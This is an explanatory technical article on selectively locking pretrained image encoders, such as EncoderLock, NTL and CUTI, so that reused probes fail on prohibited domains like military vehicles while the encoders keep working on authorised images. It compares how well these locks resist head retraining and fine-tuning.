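# Locking pretrained image encoders against transfer to prohibited domains

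## Image encoders, probing, and what a selective lock must do

An image encoder is the part of a neural network that turns a picture into a feature vector, a list of numbers that represents the picture's content. An organisation trains the encoder once on a very large collection of images, and other people reuse it for their own tasks. Pictures with similar content tend to get similar vectors, so users can train a small classifier, called a head, on the vectors alone. A new head can often sort images into categories the encoder's makers never considered, including some they would have refused to help with.

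Selective locking is meant to prevent this for chosen kinds of image. Before releasing the encoder, its owner changes some of its weights, the numbers set during training, so that a new head fails on prohibited images but still works on permitted ones. Ding, Zhou and colleagues built one such lock, EncoderLock, in *Probe-Me-Not* (2024). In one test case, the owner of an encoder for everyday photographs wants to stop people from reusing it to classify military vehicles.

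### From picture to label

An encoder *f* turns an image *x* into a feature vector *z* = *f*(*x*), which normally has the same length whatever the picture shows. Google Cloud's *Gemini Embedding 2*, for instance, returns 3,072 numbers by default. The simplest head is linear. For each class, it multiplies every number in the vector by a separate weight, adds up the results and a constant, and then chooses the class with the highest total. A linear head for ten classes on a vector of 3,072 numbers therefore has 30,730 adjustable values. The largest encoder in Meta's *DINOv3* (2025) family has 7 billion, and Meta trained it on 1.7 billion images. Nearly all the cost is in training the encoder, and anyone who reuses it avoids that cost.

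A good encoder serves many tasks. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026), a paper on network design, compares several published encoders, keeping their weights fixed and training a new linear head for nearly every dataset. A mid-sized DINOv3 encoder reached 94.47% accuracy on dishes of food, 96.54% on pet breeds and 81.97% on aircraft models, but only 55.39% on a dataset of places, so its generality has limits.

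Unsurprisingly, an encoder for everyday photographs helps with military vehicles. ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs for training such encoders, has 1,000 classes, and *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (2026) includes "tank" and "half track" among the forty vehicle classes it selects from them. An encoder trained on all of ImageNet has therefore already been trained to tell a tank from a tractor. Even without those two classes, it would need features for wheels, hulls and long metal tubes.

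### Probing, full fine-tuning and prompting

Probing means training a new head while the encoder is frozen, meaning its weights do not change. In the military example, a user collects labelled photographs of tanks, armoured carriers and artillery, passes each one through the encoder, and keeps the resulting vector with its label. The user then fits a head, called the probe, to those pairs. To classify a new photograph, the user passes it through the same encoder and gives the resulting vector to the probe.

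The user can do all of this without a copy of the encoder. Google Cloud's *Multimodal embeddings API* is a hosted service that accepts images and returns vectors, and its documentation lists image classification as a use.

A probe's performance depends partly on how the user trains it. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark for images of the retina, uses one training recipe for every encoder to make the comparison fair, and notes that other choices could change the absolute scores. Someone trying to get around a lock has no reason to stick to one recipe, and can train many heads and keep the best.

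Full fine-tuning continues to train the encoder's own weights on the new task, which requires access to those weights and more computing power than probing. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) compared the two methods on six datasets. When the test images came from the same distribution as the training images, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and linear probing 82.9%. On ten test sets that departed from the training distribution, probing was more accurate, at 66.2% against 59.3%. A user restricted to probing therefore loses little accuracy, at least where the encoder's features already suit the task.

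Prompting changes the input image and leaves the encoder as it is. *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user can learn an overlay or other change to the pixels, add it to every image before the encoder processes it, and train a light head on the output. The user usually learns the overlay by tracing errors back through the encoder. If the encoder is available only through a service, the user can instead nudge the overlay in a random direction and in the opposite direction, compare the errors, and move towards the smaller one. Prompting has tended to be less accurate than training the model itself, and *Visual Prompting Reimagined* (2026) still reports a noticeable gap.

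In *Probe-Me-Not*, Ding and colleagues focus on probing because it takes less compute and is more stable than full fine-tuning, and is more accurate than prompting. That is a reasonable starting point, but prompting works through the same hosted services as probing, and the paper's list of attacker capabilities does not include the learned image changes that prompting can use.

### Which uses a lock should stop

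A domain is a set of images together with a task. Ding and colleagues divide domains into three groups:

- The **authorised domain** is the one on which the encoder must keep working. Papers on transfer learning usually call it the source.
- The **prohibited domain** is the one on which the owner wants reuse to fail, usually called the target.
- An **admissible domain** is any other. People may use the encoder there, but the owner does not guarantee how well it will perform.

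In the military test, the authorised domain was ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes that includes churches, golf balls, English springer spaniels and garbage trucks. The prohibited domain was photographs of military vehicles, and the admissible domains were ordinary vehicles, weapons from a video game, and animals. The encoder came from ResNet-18, a fairly small image network. Before locking, a probe reached 96.59% on the authorised domain and 60.55% on the prohibited one. After the strongest version of the lock, the figures were 94.17% and 11.48%.

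Owners already prohibit some uses of their encoders in their terms of use. Under Meta's *DINOv3 License* (2025), users agree not to use the encoders for activities subject to the US arms-export rules or for end uses that trade controls prohibit, "including those related to military or warfare purposes". The licence gives Meta grounds to act against a user who breaks it, if Meta finds out, but it doesn't make a tank classifier built on the encoder less accurate. A lock would put part of the same restriction into the weights.

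A watermark, an older kind of protection, helps an owner prove that a model is theirs. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, make one by planting a neuron that responds strongly to one secret image but not to natural images. If a stolen copy turns up, the owner can run the secret image through it and check for that response. The watermark does not restrict what a thief can use the model for.

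A key-based lock makes a model usable only by people who hold a key. In the version that Sutton and colleagues built, extra components corrupt the model's internal signals unless the user inserts a small secret patch into a corner of the image. The model is of little use for any task without the patch, but a user who adds it gets full performance on tanks as well as churches. Sutton and colleagues call this simply "locking", which is easy to confuse with EncoderLock. A selective lock has no key and treats all users alike, so its effect depends only on the kind of image.

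### The threat model

A threat model defines what the attacker and the defender can each do, and a lock that holds under one threat model may fail under another. In *Probe-Me-Not*, the attacker is a user who sends images to the encoder and gets feature vectors back, without knowing the encoder's structure or weights. The user can train any head on those vectors, with any architecture, learning rate or training algorithm, and has about 10% of the data from the prohibited domain. To simulate this, *Probe-Me-Not* trains each new head on a tenth of the training images and tests it on the whole test set.

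Ding and colleagues leave out attempts to copy the encoder by querying it many times, and attackers who hold the weights and can retrain the whole encoder. The second omission is a serious limit in practice, because DINOv3 is available for download, and so is the large Facebook vision transformer they used in their most realistic test.

The owner has full control of the encoder before release and may change its structure, weights or training. After release, the owner knows nothing about the heads that users train and cannot see their data, so cannot tell whether somebody is sending in photographs of tanks. The assumption that users' data is hidden fits an encoder that runs privately on a customer's own machine. It fits less well with an ordinary hosted service, where the owner's servers receive the images and the owner could, in principle, screen them, so a lock matters most where nobody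 can do that screening.

The attacker could instead ignore the encoder and train a model from scratch on the same prohibited images. Ding and colleagues use that model's accuracy as a baseline. They count a locked encoder as secure if probing it gives no better accuracy than training from scratch, since the encoder then gives the attacker no advantage, and if accuracy on the authorised domain has dropped little.

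### Three demands on a lock

The lock must keep accuracy on the authorised domain nearly intact, and preferably do little harm to admissible domains. This is hard because domains share many of the encoder's weights. In the military example, the authorised photographs include garbage trucks, so the owner cannot simply remove whatever the encoder uses to recognise a large vehicle.

A selective lock must also resist any head the user might train. It has to damage the feature vectors themselves, because the user can replace the head that the owner ships. This is hard because one good head is enough for success on the authorised domain, while every head must fail on the prohibited domain, including heads with several layers that can separate classes where a linear head cannot. The owner can test only some of these heads before release.

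Finally, the owner needs to be able to build the lock with little or no data from the prohibited domain, because those images may be scarce or expensive to label. Ding and colleagues consider owners who have labelled images, unlabelled images, or only a text description. An owner who has only a narrow sample may block that sample and miss the rest of the domain.

### The digit datasets

Much of the evidence on locks comes from image datasets of the digits 0 to 9. Recognising digits is harmless, but researchers use these datasets because they are small and share the same ten labels while looking quite different, so one can serve as the authorised domain and another as the prohibited one.

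- **MNIST** consists of handwritten digits in greyscale, centred on a plain background.
- **USPS** consists of handwritten digits from US mail, also in greyscale.
- **SVHN** (Street View House Numbers) consists of colour photographs of the numbers on buildings.
- **MNIST-M** consists of MNIST digits blended into patches of colour photographs.
- **Synthetic Digits** consists of digits that a computer has drawn from typefaces, with varied colours, positions and backgrounds.

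### Chance level, relative drop and retained skill

An accuracy figure means little without the chance level, the accuracy of guessing. With *k* equally common classes, chance is 1/*k*, so it is 10% for the digits and 1% for a set of 100 classes. If one class is much more common than the others, always naming it does better than 1/*k*. Ding and colleagues do not state how many classes their military set has, so although the fall to 11.48% is large, we cannot tell how close it comes to chance.

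Their main measure is the relative drop, the accuracy lost through the lock divided by the accuracy before it:

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

The owner wants a high relative drop in accuracy on the prohibited domain and a low one on the authorised domain. However, this measure doesn't correct for the accuracy a probe would get by guessing, so two locks that both work completely can score differently. A ten-class probe that falls from 90.40% to chance has a relative drop of 89%, while one that falls from 43.74% to chance has a relative drop of 77%.

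Retained skill corrects for this by subtracting the chance level first:

retained skill = (accuracy after − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

The share of the probe's above-chance accuracy that remains after locking is 100% if the lock has changed nothing and 0% if the probe performs at chance. Ding and colleagues do not report this share, but readers can calculate it from their accuracies whenever the number of classes is known.

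In one case, Synthetic Digits was the authorised domain, SVHN was the prohibited one, and the encoder came from the image network VGG-11. The lock reduced the probe's accuracy on SVHN from 90.40% to 41.42%, a relative drop of 54% (48.98 / 90.40). Chance accuracy is 10%, so the retained skill, meaning the share of above-chance accuracy that the probe kept, was 39% (31.42 / 80.40).

The table compares this case with two others that Ding and colleagues measured with VGG-11. The last two columns are calculated from their accuracies, with chance accuracy at 10%.

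| Authorised domain | Prohibited domain | Before | After | Relative drop | Retained skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Digits | SVHN | 90.40% | 41.42% | 54% | 39% |
| MNIST | SVHN | 43.74% | 18.98% | 57% | 27% |
| MNIST | USPS | 96.35% | 8.47% | 91% | −2% |

The two SVHN cases have almost the same relative drop, but the encoder locked with Synthetic Digits as its authorised domain leaves the attacker with noticeably more retained skill. It also leaves a far more accurate classifier, at 41% against 19%, because the unlocked encoder was much better at house numbers to begin with. The small negative value for USPS means that the probe did slightly worse than chance, so its retained skill is effectively zero.

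## Non-transferable learning, and why a new head can undo it

Non-transferable learning (NTL) trains a model to work on an authorised domain and fail on a prohibited one, whereas researchers studying transfer usually try to make a model work on more kinds of image than its training data covered. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers this way in *Non-Transferable Learning*. They saw it as a way for owners to control what people do with a model. One of their examples is a company that trains a recommendation system on adults' data and wants to keep teenagers from using it.

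Unlike EncoderLock, NTL protects a whole classifier, including its head. The usual test is to run images from the prohibited domain through that classifier and count the errors. A model can pass this test and still be useful in that domain to someone who replaces the head.

### The training objective

NTL needs labelled images from both domains. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a single number that combines what the owner wants on each domain:

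L = L_S − min(β, α · L_T · L_dis)

- L_S is the model's error on authorised images (S for "source"). It measures how far the predicted class probabilities are from the correct label, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and is zero when the model is certain and right.
- L_T is the same error on prohibited images (T for "target").
- L_dis is a distance between the feature vectors of the two domains.
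- α scales the product of L_T and L_dis, and β is a ceiling on it. Wang, Xu and colleagues set them to 0.1 and 1.

Because of the minus sign, minimising L lowers the authorised error and raises the prohibited error and the distance. L_T has no upper limit, so without the ceiling the model could keep reducing the loss by becoming more confidently wrong about prohibited images, even as it got worse on authorised ones. Once the scaled product reaches β, increasing it further no longer changes L, so only the authorised error matters. The exact scale seems unimportant. With MNIST authorised and USPS prohibited, values of α from 0.01 to 0.5 all gave between 97.6% and 98.6% accuracy on MNIST and about 14% on USPS.

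Wang, Xu and colleagues first considered a simpler loss without L_dis. They worried that it might change mainly the head and leave the encoder almost as it was. Anyone with a few labelled prohibited images could then easily restore the accuracy by probing, that is, by retraining the head. They added L_dis to push the change into the encoder. The loss multiplies L_T by L_dis, so a large error on prohibited images has little effect on the loss unless the feature vectors have also moved apart.

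### Maximum mean discrepancy

The distance in NTL is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard way to compare two distributions. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives its square as:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(X, X′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)] + E[k(Y, Y′)]

Here P is the distribution of authorised feature vectors and Q the distribution of prohibited ones. X and X′ are independent random draws from P, Y and Y′ are independent random draws from Q, and E means the average. The kernel k is a similarity score for two vectors. NTL uses the Gaussian kernel, which in its simplest form is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²). It equals 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. MMD² is the sum of the average similarities within each domain, minus twice the average similarity between the domains. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical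 (*Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling*, 2026).

Suppose each feature vector is a single number and each domain contains two images, a 3 and a 7. In the authorised domain, the 3 has the feature value 0 and the 7 has the feature value 1. Two random draws from this domain are the same image half the time, with similarity 1, and different images half the time, with similarity exp(−1) = 0.368, so the average similarity is 0.684. If the prohibited 3 and 7 also have the values 0 and 1, the average similarity is 0.684 within the prohibited domain and between the two domains as well, so MMD² is 0.684 − 2 × 0.684 + 0.684 = 0.

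Now suppose that training moves the prohibited 3 to position 5 and the prohibited 7 to position 6. The similarity between the domains is now practically zero, and MMD² rises to 0.684 + 0.684 = 1.368, so the domains are far apart, as NTL requires. But the prohibited 3 and 7 are still one unit apart, so a new head can separate them with a boundary at 5.5.

### Results with the original head

Wang, Xu and colleagues tested every pairing of the five datasets of digit images using VGG-11. With MNIST-M authorised and USPS prohibited, an ordinary model trained only on MNIST-M reached 80.0% accuracy on USPS, while the NTL model reached 13.7%. Accuracy on MNIST-M fell from 91.3% to 89.2%. The average relative drop in accuracy was around 80% on prohibited domains and 1.0% to 2.3% on authorised ones.

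They also checked whether further training could remove the protection. The prohibited domain consisted of authorised images with a faint pixel pattern added. In one test, they replaced the head with a random one and trained the whole model on 30% of the original training images. Accuracy on patterned MNIST digits stayed at 10.4%. The new head in that test learned from authorised images, whereas someone probing for a prohibited task would train it on correctly labelled prohibited images, which is a much more direct way to recover the missing ability.

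### Blocking everything except the authorised domain

An owner may not know which domain to prohibit, or may have no images from it. For these cases, Wang, Xu and colleagues developed a "source-only" version of NTL, which generates its own substitute for the prohibited domain.

The method begins by training a generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other. The generator turns random noise and a chosen digit label into an image, while the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones and to identify the digit. Once the generator can imitate the authorised domain, further training pushes its images away from that domain, up to a set distance measured by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A second part of the loss keeps the digits recognisable, since otherwise the generator could increase the distance by producing noise.

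The digit experiments used five distances, from 0.1 to 0.5. The method also freezes different parts of the generator, which gives four directions at each distance. NTL then treats all the generated images as prohibited. The idea is that a model that fails on domains closely surrounding the authorised one should also fail on domains further away.

This mostly worked with the original head. With USPS authorised, the average relative drop in accuracy on the other four datasets was 82.6%. With Synthetic Digits authorised, it was 61.1%, and the model still classified 39.2% of MNIST digits correctly, down from 60.4%. However, source-only NTL tries to block every domain the owner has not authorised, so it leaves no admissible domains. That could suit a company selling a model for one job, but a general-purpose encoder would lose most of its value.

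### CUTI: authorised style on prohibited content

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Barrier*, proposed a successor called the compact un-transferable isolation domain (CUTI). They argued that NTL's distance ignores class labels and so can harm recognition on the authorised domain. In the small example, MMD also rises if the authorised 3 and 7 move closer together, which would make them harder to tell apart.

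CUTI separates an image's content from its style. Content is the structure that identifies the object, and style includes texture, brightness and background. Each layer of a network produces many channels of features. Wang, Wang and colleagues treat each channel's mean and variance as style, and what remains after normalising them away as content.

The method then builds a third domain between the other two. At each of five stages in the network, a small module measures the mean and variance of an authorised image's features and passes them through a learned layer. The module then multiplies a prohibited image's features by one result and adds the other. The blended features keep the prohibited image's content but have a style close to the authorised one.

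Training alternates between two losses. In even-numbered passes through the data, the model learns to classify authorised images correctly and blended ones incorrectly. In odd-numbered passes, the original prohibited images replace the blended ones. If the model fails even when the style is nearly authorised, it should work only on images very close to the authorised domain. A second version of CUTI, for owners who have no prohibited images, uses generated images with random styles.

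With the original head, CUTI did better than NTL. Across twelve pairs of digit datasets, Wang, Wang and colleagues report that CUTI cut accuracy on prohibited domains by an average of 84.9% in relative terms, compared with 76.3% for NTL, with almost no loss on authorised domains. With MNIST-M authorised, accuracy on USPS fell from 88.4% to 6.8%.

### Why the prohibited classes can survive

A probe can separate the prohibited classes only if they occupy different places in feature space. The distance between those places and the authorised domain doesn't matter. The table extends the earlier example, with the authorised 3 and 7 still at 0 and 1.

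| Prohibited 3 | Prohibited 7 | MMD² | Can a new head separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 5 | 6 | 1.368 | Yes |
| 5.45 | 5.55 | 1.679 | Yes |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1.684 | No |

MMD increases as the prohibited images bunch together, so NTL somewhat favors merging the classes. But almost all of that increase comes before the classes merge completely. With the two digits at 5.45 and 5.55, MMD is within 0.3% of its value for a full merger, and a head can still separate them by multiplying the small gap by a large weight. Real feature vectors have many more dimensions, and NTL combines several kernels of different widths, but the same problem remains.

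The theory behind NTL leaves the same gap. Wang, Xu and colleagues chose MMD to make feature vectors contain more information about which domain an image came from. With two equally common domains, that information is at most one bit. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes about 3.3 bits, and a vector of several hundred numbers can easily encode both the domain and the digit.

They also argue that raising the prohibited error removes information about the digit from the features. The proof assumes that the head's prediction contains all the information the features contain about the digit. This is a fair assumption for a good head, but NTL deliberately trains the head to be wrong. Suppose a head labels every 3 as an 8 and every 8 as a 3. It gets all of those images wrong, but it can do this consistently only if the features distinguish 3s from 8s, so a new head would only have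 to learn the correct labels.

CUTI does even less to prevent this, because its loss depends only on the final predictions. Training can increase error on the prohibited domain by changing the encoder, the head or both, and any change to the head is lost when a user replaces it.

Ding and colleagues plotted the feature vectors of models with MNIST-M as the authorised domain and USPS as the prohibited one, to see whether images still grouped by class. USPS images of the same digit still clustered together after NTL, and the clusters were even clearer after CUTI.

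### Retraining the head

Ding and colleagues tested this directly by training new heads on VGG-11 models protected by each method. They froze the convolutional layers as the encoder, discarded all the dense layers that followed, and trained a new head on a tenth of the prohibited training images. The table gives the new head's accuracy on the prohibited domain for all nine pairs they report. The last column is the supervised version of EncoderLock, which uses labelled prohibited images and trains against a succession of new heads.

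| Authorised | Prohibited | Unprotected | NTL | CUTI | EncoderLock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-M | USPS | 94.7% | 77.3% | 90.6% | 17.8% |
| MNIST | USPS | 96.4% | 78.1% | 93.6% | 8.5% |
| SVHN | USPS | 92.7% | 88.4% | 91.3% | 19.7% |
| Synthetic Digits | MNIST | 97.1% | 90.6% | 96.0% | 11.9% |
| SVHN | MNIST-M | 71.5% | 72.6% | 61.5% | 14.6% |
| Synthetic Digits | MNIST-M | 71.5% | 56.1% | 66.1% | 40.9% |
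| MNIST | MNIST-M | 68.2% | 33.7% | 56.1% | 23.2% |
| USPS | MNIST-M | 65.2% | 12.8% | 33.7% | 15.6% |
| USPS | Synthetic Digits | 87.1% | 28.2% | 77.7% | 16.9% |

In the first row, new heads undid most of the protection. With their original heads, the NTL and CUTI models scored 13.7% and 6.8% on the same pair of datasets in their developers' own tests. With new heads, they scored 77.3% and 90.6%. The original-head and new-head scores come from separately trained models, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Across all nine pairs, average accuracy on the prohibited domain was 82.7% for the unprotected encoder, 59.8% after NTL, 74.1% after CUTI and 18.8% after EncoderLock.

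NTL and CUTI also reduced accuracy on the authorised domain more than their developers' results suggest. That accuracy averaged 97.4% before protection, 88.6% after NTL, 83.8% after CUTI and 96.0% after EncoderLock. With SVHN authorised and USPS prohibited, CUTI cut accuracy on SVHN from 94.0% to 62.1% but lowered accuracy on USPS by only 1.4 points.

The two pairs with USPS as the authorised domain are exceptions for NTL. It cut the new head's accuracy to 12.8% on MNIST-M, slightly lower than EncoderLock did, and to 28.2% on Synthetic Digits. So a new head does not always undo NTL, and separating the domains can also destroy the information needed to tell the classes apart.

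The results on admissible domains suggest a reason. USPS is greyscale, and both of the prohibited datasets are in colour. When MNIST-M was the prohibited domain, NTL also reduced accuracy on SVHN from 58.2% to 19.3% and on Synthetic Digits from 87.1% to 33.8%, although neither was prohibited. Accuracy on greyscale MNIST stayed at 93.4%. The pattern was similar when MNIST was authorised and USPS prohibited, both of them greyscale. A probe still reached 78.1% on USPS after NTL, but accuracy roughly halved on all three colour datasets. NTL seems to have made these encoders worse at colourful, cluttered images in general, which counted as success when the prohibited domain consisted of such images.

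EncoderLock also reduced accuracy on data it was not meant to block. With MNIST authorised and USPS prohibited, accuracy on Synthetic Digits fell from 69.6% to 14.5%. EncoderLock's developers ran the whole comparison and give a single figure for each case, with no measure of variation across repeated runs. The gaps in most rows are far too big for this to change the overall result, but 12.8% and 15.6% are too close to rank the two methods.

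### Fine-tuning the protected models

*Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) provides a separate check by surveying the field and testing five protection methods against fifteen attacks in a benchmark called NTLBench. The methods are NTL; CUTI; CUPI, which is related to CUTI; H-NTL, which trains a model to judge prohibited images by style instead of content; and SOPHON, which simulates fine-tuning during training to make the model resist it.

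NTLBench covers nine groups of datasets, but the reported attacks all use one pair, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, both collections of photographs with ten classes each. The network was VGG-13. Each attacker had 10% of the training set and up to 50 passes through it. An unprotected model trained only on the authorised domain scored 65.7% on the prohibited one.

The table shows accuracy on the prohibited domain. Where an attack has several variants, the figure is the highest that any of them reached.

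| Method | Before attack | New last layer only | Fine-tuning on labelled prohibited images | Adaptation with unlabelled prohibited images | TransNTL (authorised images only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 9.9% | 9.6% | 37.8% | 52.8% | 44.3% |
| CUTI | 10.7% | 9.7% | 15.9% | 63.8% | 61.0% |
| H-NTL | 9.9% | 9.7% | 53.3% | 42.1% | 63.7% |
| SOPHON | 24.8% | 16.8% | 72.9% | 56.7% | 60.1% |
| CUPI | 11.3% | 12.1% | 58.4% | 43.6% | 60.6% |

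NTL and CUTI both stayed near chance with a new last layer, which seems to contradict the EncoderLock comparison, but the two tests replaced different parts of the network. Ding and colleagues removed every dense layer and fed the convolutional layers' output to a new head. Hong and colleagues replaced only the last dense layer, so the new layer's input had already passed through the other, protected dense layers. NTL and CUTI may do much of their damage in those dense layers, leaving usable features in earlier layers. The datasets also differ, and neither group tested this explanation. If it is right, the protection depends on which layer's output a user can get, and anyone with the weights can choose an earlier layer.

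The other attacks go beyond probing by changing the encoder's own weights. CUTI seems to resist fine-tuning on labelled prohibited images, reaching only 15.9% accuracy on them. But its accuracy on authorised images fell from 85.1% to 13.3% in the same run, which suggests that the training broke down. A more careful attacker might have done better, especially as the same model reached 63.8% when the attacker had prohibited images without labels. That attack used PLUE, one of six published methods for adapting a model to unlabelled images. Some of the other methods failed, and two of them left both NTL and CUTI at or below 10%.

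TransNTL attacks a protected model using only authorised images. Training with NTL or CUTI also makes a model do badly on slightly distorted authorised images, and TransNTL exploits this side effect. The attacker distorts some authorised images and trains the model to give them the same predictions as the clean originals. This repairs the model's ability to generalise and restores much of its accuracy on the prohibited domain. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same images had left NTL at about 10% accuracy on that domain, while TransNTL raised it to 44.3% and brought the other four methods to at least 60%.

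## Choosing which weights to change

NTL and CUTI retrain a whole network, whereas EncoderLock changes only a small fraction of the encoder's weights. The encoder's owner therefore has to find weights that matter for prohibited images but hardly matter for authorised ones. Ding and colleagues call this procedure domain-aware weight selection.

The procedure rests on two premises, one of which is that different domains rely on different weights. To illustrate this, Ding and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST and compared how sensitive the weights in one layer were to MNIST images and to USPS images. The two patterns differed clearly, even though the datasets are similar. Because the comparison covers only one layer of one network, it shows that the premise can hold, but not that it usually does.

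The other premise is that networks have more weights than they need. Compression methods can delete many of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy, so an encoder should be able to keep its accuracy on the authorised domain when a few thousand of its weights change.

### Scoring the weights

The selection uses gradients. The gradient of a loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. If the gradient is 0.5, raising the weight by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005.

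Each round of selection has five steps:

1. Draw one batch of images from the authorised domain and one from the prohibited domain.
2. Run each batch through the encoder and a head for that domain, and calculate the errors L_S (authorised) and L_T (prohibited).
3. Calculate the gradient of both errors with respect to every weight in the encoder.
4. Give each weight the score |gradient of L_T / gradient of L_S|.
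5. Take the N weights with the highest scores and add them to the set from earlier rounds.

Training then adjusts every weight in the set and no others, using a loss that rewards low error on the authorised domain and high error on the prohibited one. The next round starts with new batches. After R rounds, the set contains at most M = N × R weights, which is the lock's total budget. It may contain fewer, because the procedure stops early once a freshly trained head does badly enough on the prohibited domain.

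Selecting the weights takes little time: with ResNet-18 and full-size photographs, it took 1.45 seconds, compared with 59.2 seconds for adjusting them. The paper's algorithm and text both put the prohibited-domain gradient in the numerator of the selection ratio, but a summary slide from Ding and colleagues' conference talk inverts the ratio. Using the slide's version would select the weights that matter most to the authorised domain.

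### What the ratio favours

Suppose an encoder has four weights with the following gradients.

| Weight | Prohibited gradient | Authorised gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 200 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

If N is 1, the procedure picks weight 2, which hardly matters to either task. Weight 3 looks like the obvious choice, since it matters a great deal to the prohibited task and little to the authorised one. Weight 1 matters most to the prohibited task, but its low score is sensible because it matters just as much to the authorised one.

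This makes some sense, because the score measures how much error the owner adds on the prohibited task for each unit of error added on the authorised one. Weight 2 has to move 25 times as far as weight 3 to have the same effect on the prohibited task, but even then it does only a twentieth of the damage to the authorised task. The budget limits how many weights change, not how far they move, so a long move uses no more of it than a short one. But a gradient gives only the slope at the weight's current value, and the slope may be quite different further away.

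*Probe-Me-Not* does not test how the score behaves when authorised gradients are close to zero, so the following is analysis. Near-zero gradients should be common, because training an encoder on the authorised domain pushes the average gradient there towards zero. The score then depends heavily on very small denominators, which vary from batch to batch. If the next batch gave weight 2 an authorised gradient of 0.01 instead of 0.0001, its score would drop from 200 to 2 and weight 3 would rank first. If the gradient were exactly zero, the score would be infinite or undefined, and the published algorithm does not guard against this.

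A small gradient also doesn't prove that a weight is unimportant. A weight that training has tuned precisely is at a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero, but moving it in either direction may increase the error sharply. A weight that the authorised task never uses has a zero gradient too, so the gradient alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

Adding a small constant to the denominator would be a simple fix. With a constant of 0.01, the four scores become about 0.99, 1.98, 8.33 and 1.43, and weight 3 ranks first. Even without this fix, a bad choice may do little more than waste part of the budget, because the procedure selects many weights over many batches and later training can leave a useless one nearly unchanged.

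Ding and colleagues tested the score on Facebook's vision transformer and found that the largest falls in accuracy on the prohibited domain often came in the early rounds. They take this as evidence that the score works, concluding that the procedure finds the most sensitive weights first. But accuracy also has the furthest to fall in the early rounds, so almost any effective method might produce the same pattern. A better test would compare the score with a random choice of the same number of weights, or with a ranking by prohibited-domain gradient alone, but they ran neither comparison.

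### How many weights change

The supervised lock changes very few weights. The table gives the average share of weights changed for each authorised domain across the digit experiments, in parts per thousand (‰), and the number of weights this implies if the share refers to the whole network. VGG-11 has 133 million weights and ResNet-18 has 11.4 million.

| Authorised domain | VGG-11 share | Implied number | ResNet-18 share | Implied number |
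|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.63‰ | 83,800 | 0.31‰ | 3,500 |
| USPS | 0.43‰ | 57,200 | 0.29‰ | 3,300 |
| SVHN | 2.50‰ | 332,500 | 0.41‰ | 4,700 |
| MNIST-M | 0.99‰ | 131,700 | 0.13‰ | 1,500 |
| Synthetic Digits | 1.78‰ | 236,700 | 0.18‰ | 2,100 |

These shares are in per mille (‰), and reading them as percentages would make them ten times too large. The published version of the paper prints the per mille sign in every row, and its text is consistent with that unit. The ten shares average 0.765‰, or 0.0765%, and Ding and colleagues say that less than 0.08% of the weights change on average. They also give the highest ResNet-18 share as 0.041%, which matches 0.41‰.

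The stated budget is harder to reconcile with the VGG-11 results. Ding and colleagues give N = 100 and R = 100 as the default settings for the supervised lock, so it should change at most 10,000 weights. The ResNet-18 counts are all well below that limit, but the VGG-11 counts exceed it by a factor of 6 to 33.

The size of the network used in the calculation may explain part of the discrepancy. Most of VGG-11's weights are in its dense layers, which belong to the head in these experiments, and the convolutional encoder has only about 9.2 million. If the shares refer to the encoder alone, the implied numbers for USPS, MNIST and MNIST-M fall to about 4,000, 5,800 and 9,100, all within the budget. Synthetic Digits still comes to about 16,400 and SVHN to about 23,000, so some runs probably used larger settings than the paper lists. The version of the lock for unlabelled images has a similar discrepancy,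 as its stated limit is 20,000 weights but a ResNet-18 result implies about 37,300.

This doesn't change the broad finding, since even the highest share is one weight in 400. But anyone trying to reproduce the lock may find that 100 weights in each of 100 rounds isn't enough for VGG-11.

Ding and colleagues also varied N from 1 to 200, with MNIST authorised and USPS prohibited. When N was too small, the lock had not converged after 100 rounds, which is unsurprising because at N = 1 those rounds can change at most 100 weights. Larger values changed more weights, which they say makes the encoder less useful in general.

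Changing only a few weights can still change the encoder a lot, because training can change each one by any amount. Ding and colleagues note that researchers have used the same kind of gradient ranking to plan fault attacks, which damage a network by corrupting a few of its weights.

The score also leaves out admissible domains, and the lock badly damages accuracy on some of them. Accuracy on MNIST fell from 95.3% to 12.0% when SVHN was authorised and USPS was prohibited. Ding and colleagues attribute such losses to overlap between the weights that matter for prohibited digits and those that matter for admissible ones. An owner who wanted to preserve accuracy on a particular admissible domain could include some of its images in the authorised batch, but this would in effect make it another authorised domain.

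### Applying only half of the changes

In the military-vehicle test, Ding and colleagues applied the new values to a random share of the selected weights and left the others at their original values. This did more harm in the authorised domain than applying all the changes, which would be surprising if each selected weight were unimportant to that domain.

Accuracy on military vehicles kept falling as more of the changes were applied. Accuracy on ImageNette and on the admissible domains fell furthest when about half of the changes had been applied, then recovered as the rest were added. Results across five runs also varied most at the halfway point. The versions of the lock that work without labels showed the same pattern.

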